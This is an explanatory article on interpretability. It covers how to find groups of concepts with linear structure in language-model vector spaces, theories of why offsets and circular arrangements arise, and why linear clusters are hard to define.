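# Automatically finding groups of concepts with linear structure in a model's vector space

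## What does it mean for a group of concepts to be linear?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that predicts text. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that gives a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some groups of these points follow simple straight-line patterns. For example, the vector from France to Paris is nearly the same as the vector from Japan to Tokyo. Researchers found most of the known patterns by choosing the words first and then checking them. In automatic discovery, a program gets the vectors without any labels and has to find the groups itself.

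### Vectors and the tools for examining them

An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a word, a text or a token (a word or piece of a word). Embeddings in older models such as word2vec are static, so "bank" has the same embedding next to "river" as next to "loan". A modern language model also starts with a fixed embedding for each token, but then passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the vector based on the surrounding tokens. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. Because "bank" has a different activation in every sentence and at every layer, getting a single vector for a concept requires an extra step, such as averaging its activations over many uses. The term "concept vector" covers both static embeddings and these averages.

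Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), so it equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average from a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then repeats this, each time finding the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. If the first two directions account for nearly all the variation, the vectors lie close to a plane, however many dimensions the space has.

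The k-means algorithm splits a set of vectors into k compact groups of neighbours, where the user picks k. It places k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few of them at a time. In the version that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, set out, training minimises

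‖x − D·ReLU(E·x)‖² + λ · (number of non-zero strengths)

over many activations x. The matrix E computes a strength for every entry in the list, ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero, and the columns of D are the directions. The last term charges the network for every entry it uses (in practice through a smoother penalty, since a plain count gives training no slope to follow). Each entry, with its direction and its strength on a given input, is an SAE feature. Nobody tells the network which concepts to look for. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and a year later Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described one with 13 million features.

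### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea that meaning might follow straight lines became famous in 2013 with word2vec, a Google program that learns embeddings by predicting a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) used its embeddings to answer analogy questions by arithmetic. To answer "France is to Paris as Italy is to what?", they computed Paris − France + Italy and found that the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result, excluding the words in the question, was Rome. Earlier work by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had produced the best-known example, in which King − Man + Woman is nearest to Queen.

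For a systematic test, they wrote lists of word pairs by hand for 14 relations, five semantic (such as currencies) and nine grammatical (such as plurals), and combined the pairs into 19,544 analogy questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 of these. Their best model answered 65.6% correctly, with synonyms counted as mistakes. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points when they averaged the difference between the two words over ten example pairs instead of using one pair, as one would expect if each pair's difference were a noisy copy of a common step. The pattern also extends beyond word2vec's very simple design. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) notes that embeddings from recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, also improved greatly on these analogies as their training data grew.

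It is unclear how far the pattern extends. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, another set of word embeddings, scored 75% on the usual kind of analogy test but under 30% on BATS, a larger one.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the general claim that researchers now call the linear representation hypothesis: neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. If several properties are present, the activation is their weighted sum,

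x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where Wᵢ is the direction for property i and xᵢ its strength. A network can hold more such directions than its space has dimensions, provided that they are nearly at right angles and that few are active at once. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) has a shorter version, in which an activation is simply the sum of the vectors for the concepts it encodes.

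Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, but its meaning settled more slowly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three readings. In the first, the differences between matched words all lie along a common direction. In the second, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, with weights fitted to labelled examples) can read the concept from the activation. In the third, adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output without changing other concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects.

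A claim about a group of concepts concerns how the vectors for related concepts lie relative to one another. The fact that an activation is a sum of directions doesn't determine this, but the two ideas are connected in the analogies. If the vector for Paris is roughly "French" plus "capital city", and the vector for Tokyo is roughly "Japanese" plus "capital city", then both capitals differ from their countries by the same added vector, "capital city".

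### Three linear forms

A group of pairs has a shared offset if

b − a ≈ d − c

for any two of its pairs (a, b) and (c, d). Put differently, one vector v takes the first member of every pair close to the second. Park and colleagues use a looser version in which the differences must point the same way but may vary in length.

A group forms an ordered line if

xᵢ ≈ μ + tᵢv

where μ is a fixed point, v a direction, and tᵢ a number that rises with the natural order of the concepts, such as date or size. Lee and colleagues list latitude, longitude and the release dates of books among the quantities that researchers have found linearly represented in the Llama 2 and Pythia models. That evidence comes from linear probes, though, and a probe asks for less. It needs one direction along which places fall in order of latitude, and the places may differ in any number of other ways at the same time. An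 ordered line in the full sense allows little variation in any other direction.

A group lies near a low-dimensional affine subspace if

x ≈ μ + Wz

where the k columns of W are directions and z gives each concept its own k coordinates. With k = 1 this is a line, with k = 2 a plane. "Affine" means that the flat need not pass through the origin. The number k has to be small compared with the size of the group as well as with the dimension of the space, since any three points lie on some plane and any k + 1 points fit a k-dimensional flat perfectly.

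These forms overlap but are not equivalent. An ordered line is a one-dimensional subspace with an order on it. But a shared offset does not make a large group low-dimensional. For example, the vectors for a hundred countries may spread out in many directions, and the vectors for their capitals will have the same arrangement, shifted by the offset.

Whether the days of the week count as linear depends on which form of linearity is meant. Engels and colleagues searched through SAE features and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle. On an evenly spaced circle, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday are equally long, but their directions differ by about 51 degrees, so "next day" has no shared offset. The days don't form a line either, because Sunday leads back to Monday. The group is linear only in the sense that it fits a low-dimensional subspace,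 in this case a plane. Engels and colleagues make the same point in a footnote to their title. Chris Olah of Anthropic, responding to their work, argued that "linear" in the deeper sense means that representations combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, however many dimensions they have. A circular group can satisfy both conditions.

### A worked example

Take a toy space with three dimensions, in which the coordinates stand for "French", "Japanese" and "capital city".

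| Concept | Vector | Position in the plane (s, t) |
|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Paris | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Japan | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Tokyo | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Paris − France and Tokyo − Japan both equal (0, 0, 1). Because the two pairs share this offset, the analogy works exactly: Paris − France + Japan = (0, 1, 1), which is Tokyo.

In all four vectors the first two coordinates add up to 1. That equation describes a plane, and every point on it has the form

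(1, 0, 0) + s(−1, 1, 0) + t(0, 0, 1)

which is μ + Wz with France as μ and (s, t) as z. Here s moves from France to Japan and t from country to capital. PCA gives the same verdict: the first component carries two thirds of the variation, the second one third, and nothing is left over. The plane misses the origin, so the word "affine" is needed. A flat through the origin would have to fill the whole three-dimensional space to hold all four vectors.

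Four points can lie in a plane without the two offsets being equal. If Tokyo were at (0, 1, 2), the points would still lie in the plane, but the offsets would have lengths 1 and 2. The offsets would still be parallel, which is enough for Park and colleagues' looser version.

k-means with k = 2 does not find the relation at all. France is nearer to Paris (distance 1) than to Japan (distance about 1.41), so the algorithm returns France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo. Those groups are sensible, but neither contains the fact that the two pairs differ in the same way.

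Stretching the "capital city" coordinate by a factor of ten moves Paris to (1, 0, 10) and Tokyo to (0, 1, 10). The offset is still shared and the four points still lie in a plane, but the cosine similarity of Paris and Tokyo rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and k-means now puts the countries in one group and the capitals in the other. Yao and colleagues point out that stretching, shearing or shifting a space preserves constant offsets and flat subspaces but changes angles and distances, which cosine similarity and PCA depend on. Park and colleagues show that one can transform a language model's word vectors in this way and make a matching change to its context vectors without changing any of its predictions. Training therefore does not determine which angles and distances are the right ones, so a search that relies on them depends on a choice that training did not make.

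### The discovery task

Suppose we have N concept vectors from a model, with N in the thousands, and no labels or list of relations. The task is to find groups of these vectors and report each group's linear form and how well the group fits it. For a line or a subspace, a natural measure of fit is the share of the group's variation that the first k principal components capture. For a shared offset, one can average the differences and measure the share of their total squared length that the average accounts for. The toy example scores 1 on both measures. Real groups score lower, and their scores are meaningful only when compared with the scores of random vectors.

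Groups may overlap. For example, France belongs with Paris in one relation and with its currency in another. Many vectors may belong to no linear group. There are also too many candidate groups for a program to try them all, since ten thousand words make almost 50 million pairs and about 3 × 10³³ sets of ten.

An analogy test avoids nearly all of this work because the people who write it have already decided that Oslo goes with Norway and that capitals are worth asking about. But it cannot show how common linear groups are. Mikolov and colleagues did not draw their 14 relations at random from all the relations in the language, so a score of 65.6% describes only those relations. Lee and colleagues collect negative results for other relations. One study of Llama 2 found linear structure for gender, plurals and country–capital pairs but not for parts and wholes. Another, of GPT-J and OLMo, found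 none for companies and their chief executives, and the pairs seem to need to occur together often enough in the training text. Lee and colleagues conclude that evidence for one concept does not justify the same claim about another.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. This longer list gives far broader coverage than 14 relations, but a category missing from WordNet still could not have appeared in the results.

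Searches without labels find categories that few people would have put on a list. Lee and colleagues report that an SAE found a feature for words beginning with "w" in Pythia-70M, a small language model. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, split a model's activations into 64 clusters, and the six it examined closely included place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The drug-code cluster is only a set of nearby activations, and the post did not test whether they fit a line or a plane. A person named the cluster afterwards by looking at the examples and deciding what they had in common.

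## Why are some groups of concepts linear and others not?

Word2vec learns only from which words appear near each other in text, so the linear patterns in its embeddings, such as the one relating countries to their capitals, must come from regularities in how often words appear together. The most complete explanations of the patterns start from these regularities.

### How word counts produce a shared offset

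Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j appear close together, and P(i) and P(j) their overall frequencies. The ratio

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

is 1 if the two words have nothing to do with each other, and higher if they appear together more often than chance. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Training word2vec or GloVe amounts, roughly, to giving each word a short vector so that the dot product of any two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) is close to the PMI of the two words.

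Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or not. Each attribute multiplies M by its own factor, whatever the word's other attributes are. Suppose that, next to the word "throne", being male contributes a factor of 2 and being female 1, while being royal contributes 8 and being a commoner ½. (These numbers are invented.)

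| Word | Factors | M with "throne" | log₂ M |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2 × 8 | 16 | 4 |
| queen | 1 × 8 | 8 | 3 |
| man | 2 × ½ | 1 | 0 |
| woman | 1 × ½ | ½ | −1 |

In the last column, king minus queen is 1 and so is man minus woman. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the royal factor cancels. "Beard" or "dress" would have different factors, but the same cancellation happens for every context word c:

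log M(king, c) − log M(queen, c) = log M(man, c) − log M(woman, c)

In the full PMI table, the rows for king and queen therefore differ by the same amounts as the rows for man and woman. The standard construction keeps only the table's strongest patterns (its top eigenvectors), and each word's embedding is a fixed linear function of its row. Linear functions keep equal differences equal, so the two pairs also share an offset in the embeddings, king − queen = man − woman.

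The logarithm matters because the two differences are unequal in the raw ratios, at 8 and ½. Korchinski and colleagues show that embeddings built from M itself have nearly perfect offsets only if the attributes have weak effects of similar strength and the embedding has few dimensions. They built embeddings from M and from its logarithm, using Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the logarithmic version did better on Mikolov and colleagues' analogy questions. *Analogies Explained* (2019) had already proved that analogies follow from PMI, with explicit error terms for pairs that fit imperfectly.

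The attribute model also explains the odd result that king − queen stays close to man − woman even if one deletes every sentence that contains both members of a male–female pair. With d attributes there are 2^d possible words and 4^d entries in the co-occurrence table, and the deletion affects only 2^d of those entries. For d = 20, that is about one entry in a million. The offset can still be recovered from how often each word occurs with all the others. When Korchinski and colleagues blanked out the entries for matching pairs in the Wikipedia table, analogy accuracy fell only slightly.

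The derivation also indicates where offsets should fail, because it assumes that an attribute has the same effect, for every pair, on which words appear nearby. "Capital city" plausibly meets this assumption, since capitals tend to appear near words for embassies and parliaments in any country. A company and its chief executive differ in many ways, which vary from pair to pair, so the theory gives no reason to expect an offset. Words with several senses, such as "bank", also break the assumption.

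### Why months form a circle and years an arc

Months, years and places vary along a continuum, so yes-or-no attributes don't describe them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found a different regularity for these concepts. How often two months appear together in Wikipedia depends mostly on the number of months between them. January and March, for example, appear together about as often as June and August.

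In a PMI table for the 12 months, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles in a year. Because the PMI changes gradually with the gap, the slowest waves are the strongest, so the two leading coordinates of month t are proportional to

(cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12))

and these points lie on a circle. The faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions. The days of the week, which Engels and colleagues found in a circle, fit the same account.

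Because years don't wrap around, the leading waves put them on an open arc instead of a circle, and the arc bends through more dimensions as faster waves add to it. A linear probe can still read off the date by adding up the waves with suitable weights, much as a Fourier series builds a straight ramp out of sines. Karkada and colleagues prove that for a one-dimensional quantity, the squared error shrinks at least roughly as fast as 1/r, where r is the number of principal components the probe uses. A probe for dates can therefore succeed even on a strongly curved group.

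The circle of months, like the king–queen offset, still appears when the most direct evidence for it is removed. Karkada and colleagues removed all month–month co-occurrences from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words and built 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest. The months (without May, which is also a verb) still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, and a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

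The proofs cover only word embeddings, but the same shapes appear in the activations of large language models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for days, colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation in small steps from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the curve has some role in what the model does.

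### Which facts a language model decodes linearly

A fact like "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" relates a subject to an object. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one formula per relation could stand in for the layers that get from one to the other:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the activation at the subject's last token in an earlier layer, and o is the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the next word. W is a matrix of slopes (the Jacobian) that shows how o responds to small changes in s, averaged over eight example facts. The number β corrects these slopes, which tend to be too shallow, and b is a constant vector.

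A shared offset is the special case in which βW leaves s unchanged. Many relations need the more general formula. For example, if every athlete's vector differed from their sport's vector by the same offset, all basketball players would have the same vector. A matrix can map different players to the same sport by discarding everything about them except their sport.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, with over 10,000 facts, mainly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They measured faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the formula gives the same first token as the full model. In 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model for a majority of subjects. A version with only an offset did worse. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, even though GPT-J itself named the right person for 69 companies. They also measured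 causality by running the formula backwards to find a change to s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", making that change inside the model, and checking whether the answer switched. Relations that scored well on one measure usually scored well on the other.

Training data explains part of the difference between relations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 of the factual relations appeared together in the training text of GPT-J and two OLMo models. The average count for a relation correlated with its causality score at r = 0.82. Above a certain count, average causality exceeded 0.9, and this held at all eight points in training at which OLMo was tested. The threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Stars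 and their constellations, which appeared together only about 21 times on average, were an exception to the usual link between linearity and accuracy. OLMo-7B named the constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples, but causality was only 44%, so a model can evidently recall facts even when the relation is not very linear.

The pairs themselves may not have to be frequent. In word embeddings, offsets remain even after the pairs' co-occurrences are removed. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on the newer OLMo 3 7B with 28 relations, measuring linearity by faithfulness instead of causality. Linearity correlated slightly more with the frequency of the object alone (0.57) than with co-occurrence (0.46). Pairs may co-occur often partly because people write a lot about both things.

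A better predictor was how readily the model comes up with the answer when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Rohweder and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "Russia is known for", estimated from its activations which words it was likely to produce, and recorded how high each relation's answer ranked. This score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, even though the method used no information about the relation. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, although for one of them, Qwen3 8B, it was 0.34 before a line break was added to the prompt. The effect is therefore fairly general, but its size depends on the model and the prompt.

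Their results for individual relations vary enormously:

| Relation | Average subjects per answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Person → sport | 63.6 | 0.95 |
| Country → capital | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Landmark → country | 9.2 | 0.80 |
| Star → constellation | 11.7 | 0.47 |
| Country → currency | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| Person → mother | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Company → chief executive | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Some of these scores should be read with caution. A relation with few possible answers is easier to score well on, and the score counts only the first token of the answer. For people and their universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. The score for capitals comes from fewer than ten test countries. In a separate test on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the formula got only 12 capitals right, while the full model got all 22. The formula gave Paris for both Morocco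 and Ivory Coast. Even the relation between countries and capitals, the textbook example of a linear relation, is weaker for countries that people write about less.

Linearity also varies with the model and the wording of the question. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's activations for a sentence without the question, to reproduce the answer probabilities the model gives when asked for the sentence's tense. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities (0 means they are identical) was about 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.23 for Gemma 2 2B.

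### Relations that share the same map

The formulas for different relations overlap a good deal. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to each of the 47 relations in GPT-J, then applied it to the subjects of all the others. Most formulas worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one. The overlapping formulas included those for the gender that the model associates with occupations, university degrees and character traits. Others overlapped just because of spelling. The formula for a word's first letter, for example, also worked on superlatives, since "fastest" starts with the same letter as "fast".

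Christ and colleagues conclude that these maps extract broad properties, such as "which country", more than specific relations. This would explain why they could compress all 47 matrices, about 788 million numbers, into fewer than a million and still get better faithfulness than with separately compressed matrices. Rohweder and colleagues also found evidence for this when they replaced the matrix in the formula for capitals with the one for largest cities and kept the constant b. The modified formula still gave 12 of the 22 capitals. In this case, the matrix seems to extract information about the country, and the constant selects the capital.

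A search that recovers such a map has found real structure, but the map may not correspond to any relation a person would list. Christ and colleagues also found that their compressed maps worked on new relations only when these were close in meaning to the old ones.

### Hierarchies within separate domains

Neither the attribute theory nor the symmetry theory yet explains hierarchies, such as Osaka within Japan within Asia. Park et al. made geometric claims about WordNet's hierarchy using the fixed vectors from which a model chooses its next token. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) instead used activations from the middle layers, so they could include names that span several tokens. They studied four Llama and Qwen models across five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

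For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they fitted an affine map from a child's activation to its parent's, following Hernandez and colleagues. They then ran the map backwards from a parent, such as Japan, to get a direction for "part of Japan". To classify a new child, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation. They tested this on branches absent from the training data. In the location domain, for example, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

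In Llama 3.1 8B, this picked the right parent for 68% of locations, 89% of people, 93% of organisations, 72% of organisms and 52% of research topics. Averaging the children of each parent was right 29% to 47% of the time. The directions could also change the model's answers. For example, subtracting "part of India" and adding "part of Japan" to the activation for the Indian city of Silvassa made the model place it in Japan. Such changes made the new parent more probable than the old one in 57% to 67% of cases in four domains, and in 35% of cases for research topics. Sakata and colleagues had first removed any facts that the models got wrong, so the scores cover only known facts.

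The maps worked best when restricted to about 150–250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. That is still a lot for a search, because a map will perfectly fit any category with fewer members than the map has dimensions, whether or not the category has any structure.

Sakata and colleagues applied maps from one domain to another. The maps often still picked the right parents, but interventions using them mostly failed, and for some pairs of domains almost never worked. The directions that influence the model's output therefore lie in largely different subspaces for different domains, such as places and people.

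The arrangements inside those subspaces still look alike. Concepts group by branch, and within a branch the leading principal components often separate the levels. To compare domains that share no concepts, the study used topological data analysis, which describes how a cloud of points connects into clumps and loops as one links points farther and farther apart. The distance between these descriptions was typically 0.3–2.5 for two hierarchical domains and about 4.3 for a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. Some of the resemblance between hierarchical domains may come from processing, because their vectors had gone through a fitted map and an averaging step, while the nouns were raw activations.

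### What a search should expect to find

Shared offsets should be easiest to find where nearly every subject has its own object, people often write about both, and one attribute separates them in the same way each time. Countries and capitals meet these conditions fairly well, as do singular and plural nouns. Athletes and their sports should not have a shared offset, even if their decoding is linear, because many athletes play the same sport. A search would have to look for a matrix or a subspace instead. It should mostly miss chief executives, people's mothers and obscure constellations, but this would be little evidence about whether the model can recall those facts. Clustering the differences between word vectors can find only relations with a shared offset.

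Months should form a circle that lies close to a plane, and years an arc that needs at least two dimensions. A program that accepts only straight lines would miss both or cut the arc into short pieces. For hierarchies, the results suggest searching within one domain at a time, using more dimensions and correspondingly larger groups.

None of this suggests that a single linear map could cover the whole space. A map sends France to only one point, but France has a capital, a currency and a language. Using a separate map for each relation helps only partly, since even interventions on "belongs to" worked only with different directions for places and people. Under the attribute theory, too, an offset exists only among words the attribute applies to, and "capital city" doesn't apply to verbs. A search therefore has to work out which concepts belong together while fitting the map or subspace they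 share.

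## What makes a linear cluster hard to define?

Shared offsets, ordered lines and low-dimensional subspaces have exact definitions, but applying them requires choosing the vectors, the measure of distance, the size of the groups and the number of dimensions. Different choices produce different clusters from the same model, and more than one result often makes sense.

### Which vector stands for a concept

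Studies disagree about which vector represents a concept, even when they look only at a model's last layer. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) lists three that earlier work used: the difference between two contrasting words, the activation at the last layer, and a rescaled version of the word's unembedding vector (the fixed vector the model uses to score that word as a possible next word). Studies of the middle layers often use the directions of SAE features instead.

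*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) averages last-layer activations, first over the tokens in a name and then over its synonyms, so "German shepherd" and "alsatian" contribute to the same vector. This reduces the effect of incidental differences in wording. But if a word has several meanings, the average can be far from the activations for any of its uses.

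Suppose a space has two coordinates, "animal" and "sports equipment". The activation for "bat" is (1, 0) in texts about caves and (0, 1) in texts about baseball. If nine in ten uses are in baseball texts, the average activation is (0.1, 0.9), and a search will group "bat" with "racket". If the two meanings are equally common, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which is equally far from both groups. Keeping every activation separate avoids this problem, but the search then has far more vectors to sort, and it groups uses of words rather than concepts.

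Which concepts cluster together can depend on the choice of layer. The two meanings of "bat" share an input embedding and can separate only in later layers. In the last layer, the model uses the activation to predict the next word, so the vector at "baseball" may be closer to the vector for "bat", a likely next word, than to the one for "football".

### How to measure distance

In another invented example, the vectors are kitten (1, 0), cat (4, 0) and puppy (1, 1.5). Ordinary distance groups "kitten" with the other young animal, "puppy", which is 1.5 away, while "cat" is 3 away. Cosine similarity groups "kitten" with the other feline, "cat", which scores 1, while "puppy" scores 0.55.

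A model's choice of its next word follows neither measure. The model gives each word the score z·W + b, where z is the last activation, W the word's unembedding vector and b a constant that is usually zero, and the most probable word is the one with the highest score. Ma and Wolfinger show that this is the word with the lowest value of

‖z − W/2‖² − (b + ‖W‖²/4)

which is a squared distance minus a weight, and words with longer vectors get larger weights. If the three toy vectors are unembedding vectors and the activation is (1, 0.2), then "kitten" is the nearest word but "cat" wins, with a score of 4 against 1. The weights also carry information about meaning. For the token "Dogs" in the model Phi-2, Ma and Wolfinger found that distance alone could not tell broader terms from narrower ones. Park and colleagues' causal inner product is another attempt to choose the measure on principle.

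### How coarse the groups are, and whether they overlap

The linear form of a group can change with its size. Here are six animals in a plane:

| Dog | Vector | Cat | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chihuahua | (0, 4) | House cat | (4, 0) |
| Beagle | (1, 5) | Lynx | (5, 1) |
| Mastiff | (2, 6) | Tiger | (6, 2) |

In PCA on all six animals, 86% of the variation lies along the direction (1, −1), which separates dogs from cats. The dogs alone lie exactly on a line along (1, 1), which orders them by size, and the cats lie on a parallel line. A search for one-dimensional groups could report either one imperfect line about species or two perfect lines about size.

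Alshaikh, Bouraoui and Schockaert (2020), in *Hierarchical Linear Disentanglement of Data-Driven Conceptual Spaces*, ran into this problem in real embeddings of 11,800 organisations. For each word in the organisations' descriptions, they trained a linear classifier to predict from an organisation's vector whether its description contained the word. They then clustered the directions for the words that the classifiers predicted well. "Political" and related words gave a good direction. But "left-wing" did not, because it makes sense only for political organisations, and no flat boundary separated the left-wing ones from the rest. They could find such features when they repeated the procedure within the political group.

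Even so, a borderline member of a broad category can be a typical member of a narrower one. Alshaikh and colleagues give the example of a newspaper with a strong left-wing bias, which is a borderline political organisation but a typical left-wing one. A search that goes strictly from broad to narrow would miss the newspaper if the first step excluded it.

Linear clusters are also hard to define because they can overlap. In Xiong's example, doves and eagles fly; eagles, wolves and snakes hunt; and snakes, frogs and fish swim. An algorithm such as k-means puts each animal in only one group, so it has to separate the eagle from either the dove or the wolf. Allowing overlap solves this but greatly increases the number of possible answers. There are 203 ways to divide the six animals into non-overlapping groups. With overlap, there are 63 possible groups and about 9 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose which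 of them to report, so the search needs a further rule about which groups are worth listing.

### How many dimensions a group may have

A small enough piece of any smooth curve looks straight. Close to a point, the curve follows

x(s) ≈ x(0) + s·x′(0) + ½s²·x″(0)

where s is the distance along it. The first two terms describe a straight line and the last one the bend. On a piece a tenth as long, the bend is a hundredth as large, so relative to its length the piece is ten times straighter. In the same way, a small piece of a curved surface looks like a plane.

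The months, which form a circle in word embeddings, show what this does to a search. On an evenly spaced circle, the share of variation that a single line captures depends on how many consecutive months are in the group:

| Months in the group | Share captured by one line |
|---|---|
| 3 | 98% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 6 | 85% |
| 12 | 50% |

If a model places the months evenly around a circle, a program that accepts a line only if it captures 95% of the variation would split them into groups of three. The first group could start in December as easily as in January, because every set of three consecutive months fits a line equally well. If the program allowed two dimensions, it would put all twelve months in one group.

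A group often needs more dimensions than the concept itself has. The arc of years was one example, and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) notes that loops and sheets can also bend and twist into extra dimensions. Limiting the group to one or two dimensions would then break it up.

SAEs can break up curves too. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical curve in ten dimensions and an SAE that covers it with 500 features, each for a tiny segment. The model might use only 100 directions, spaced more coarsely than the SAE's along most of the curve but much more finely in the parts that matter for its task. The SAE's features would then describe the activations well but be the wrong units for explaining the model.

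### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the internal computations of neural networks, has an example in which two groupings are both right. Imagine a language model with a direction for each of a thousand animals, all inside a 50-dimensional subspace. Fifty other directions in the same subspace stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Any activation a in the subspace then has two complete descriptions:

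a = c₁f₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀ (animals)

a = d₁g₁ + … + d₅₀g₅₀ (attributes)

Here f and g are the directions, and c and d are their strengths. Adding the two sums gives 2a because each sum equals the activation a.

Suppose the attributes "furry" and "large" are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "rabbit" is (0.8, −0.6). The activation for a rabbit can be written as 1 × rabbit or as 0.8 × furry − 0.6 × large. Adding the two gives (1.6, −1.2), which is twice as long as the activation. Halving every strength corrects the total, but then "rabbit" has a strength of ½, while a part of the model that measures the activation along the rabbit direction gets 1. An SAE could include all 1,050 directions, but it could not give them all their true strengths and still rebuild the activation.

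Both descriptions matter because different parts of the model may use different directions. One part might use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Another might use furriness to predict whether someone with allergies will react, or use size for houses and economies as well as animals. Describing the model only in terms of animals would give the allergy mechanism up to a thousand small inputs instead of one, while describing it only in terms of attributes would give the lookup of every elephant fact fifty inputs instead of one.

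Some readers objected that such a model has no real concept of an elephant, only a bundle of attributes, and could not tell a rabbit from an elephant with the same attributes. Bushnaq accepts that the animals have no separate labels but replies that the elephant direction is still special if part of the model uses it. He also suggests a variant with fifty extra dimensions that give each animal its own random label, and expects it to have the same problem.

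If the example is right, measuring how well a grouping fits the activations cannot identify a single correct grouping, since both descriptions fit perfectly. This also bears on the claim that a model has one unique set of features. Some groupings are still better than others. Rotating the fifty attribute directions at random gives another perfect description, but probably no part of the model uses it. Whether a grouping is correct depends on what the later layers do with the activations, and more than one grouping can be correct by that standard.

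The example is hypothetical. Bushnaq thinks such cases are common but does not demonstrate one in a trained model. The Apollo post gives a smaller version with blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. An SAE could describe these with one feature per object or with separate features for colour and shape. The SAE's sparsity penalty favours one feature per object, because each input then needs one active feature instead of two, even if the model handles colour and shape separately. If three colours and three shapes are present at once in every combination, the penalty favours separate features, which need six active features instead of nine. The SAE's description does not depend on what the model does next in either case.

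Grouping the concepts in DINO, a real vision model, by task, by joint activity or by direction would give different results. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) used an SAE to extract these concepts. Those that mattered for a single task, such as finding the borders of objects, lay in a lower-dimensional subspace than random sets of concepts did. But a table of which concepts were active together showed no clear blocks, and concepts that were active together had only a weak tendency to point in similar directions (correlation 0.28).

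### Categories as convex regions

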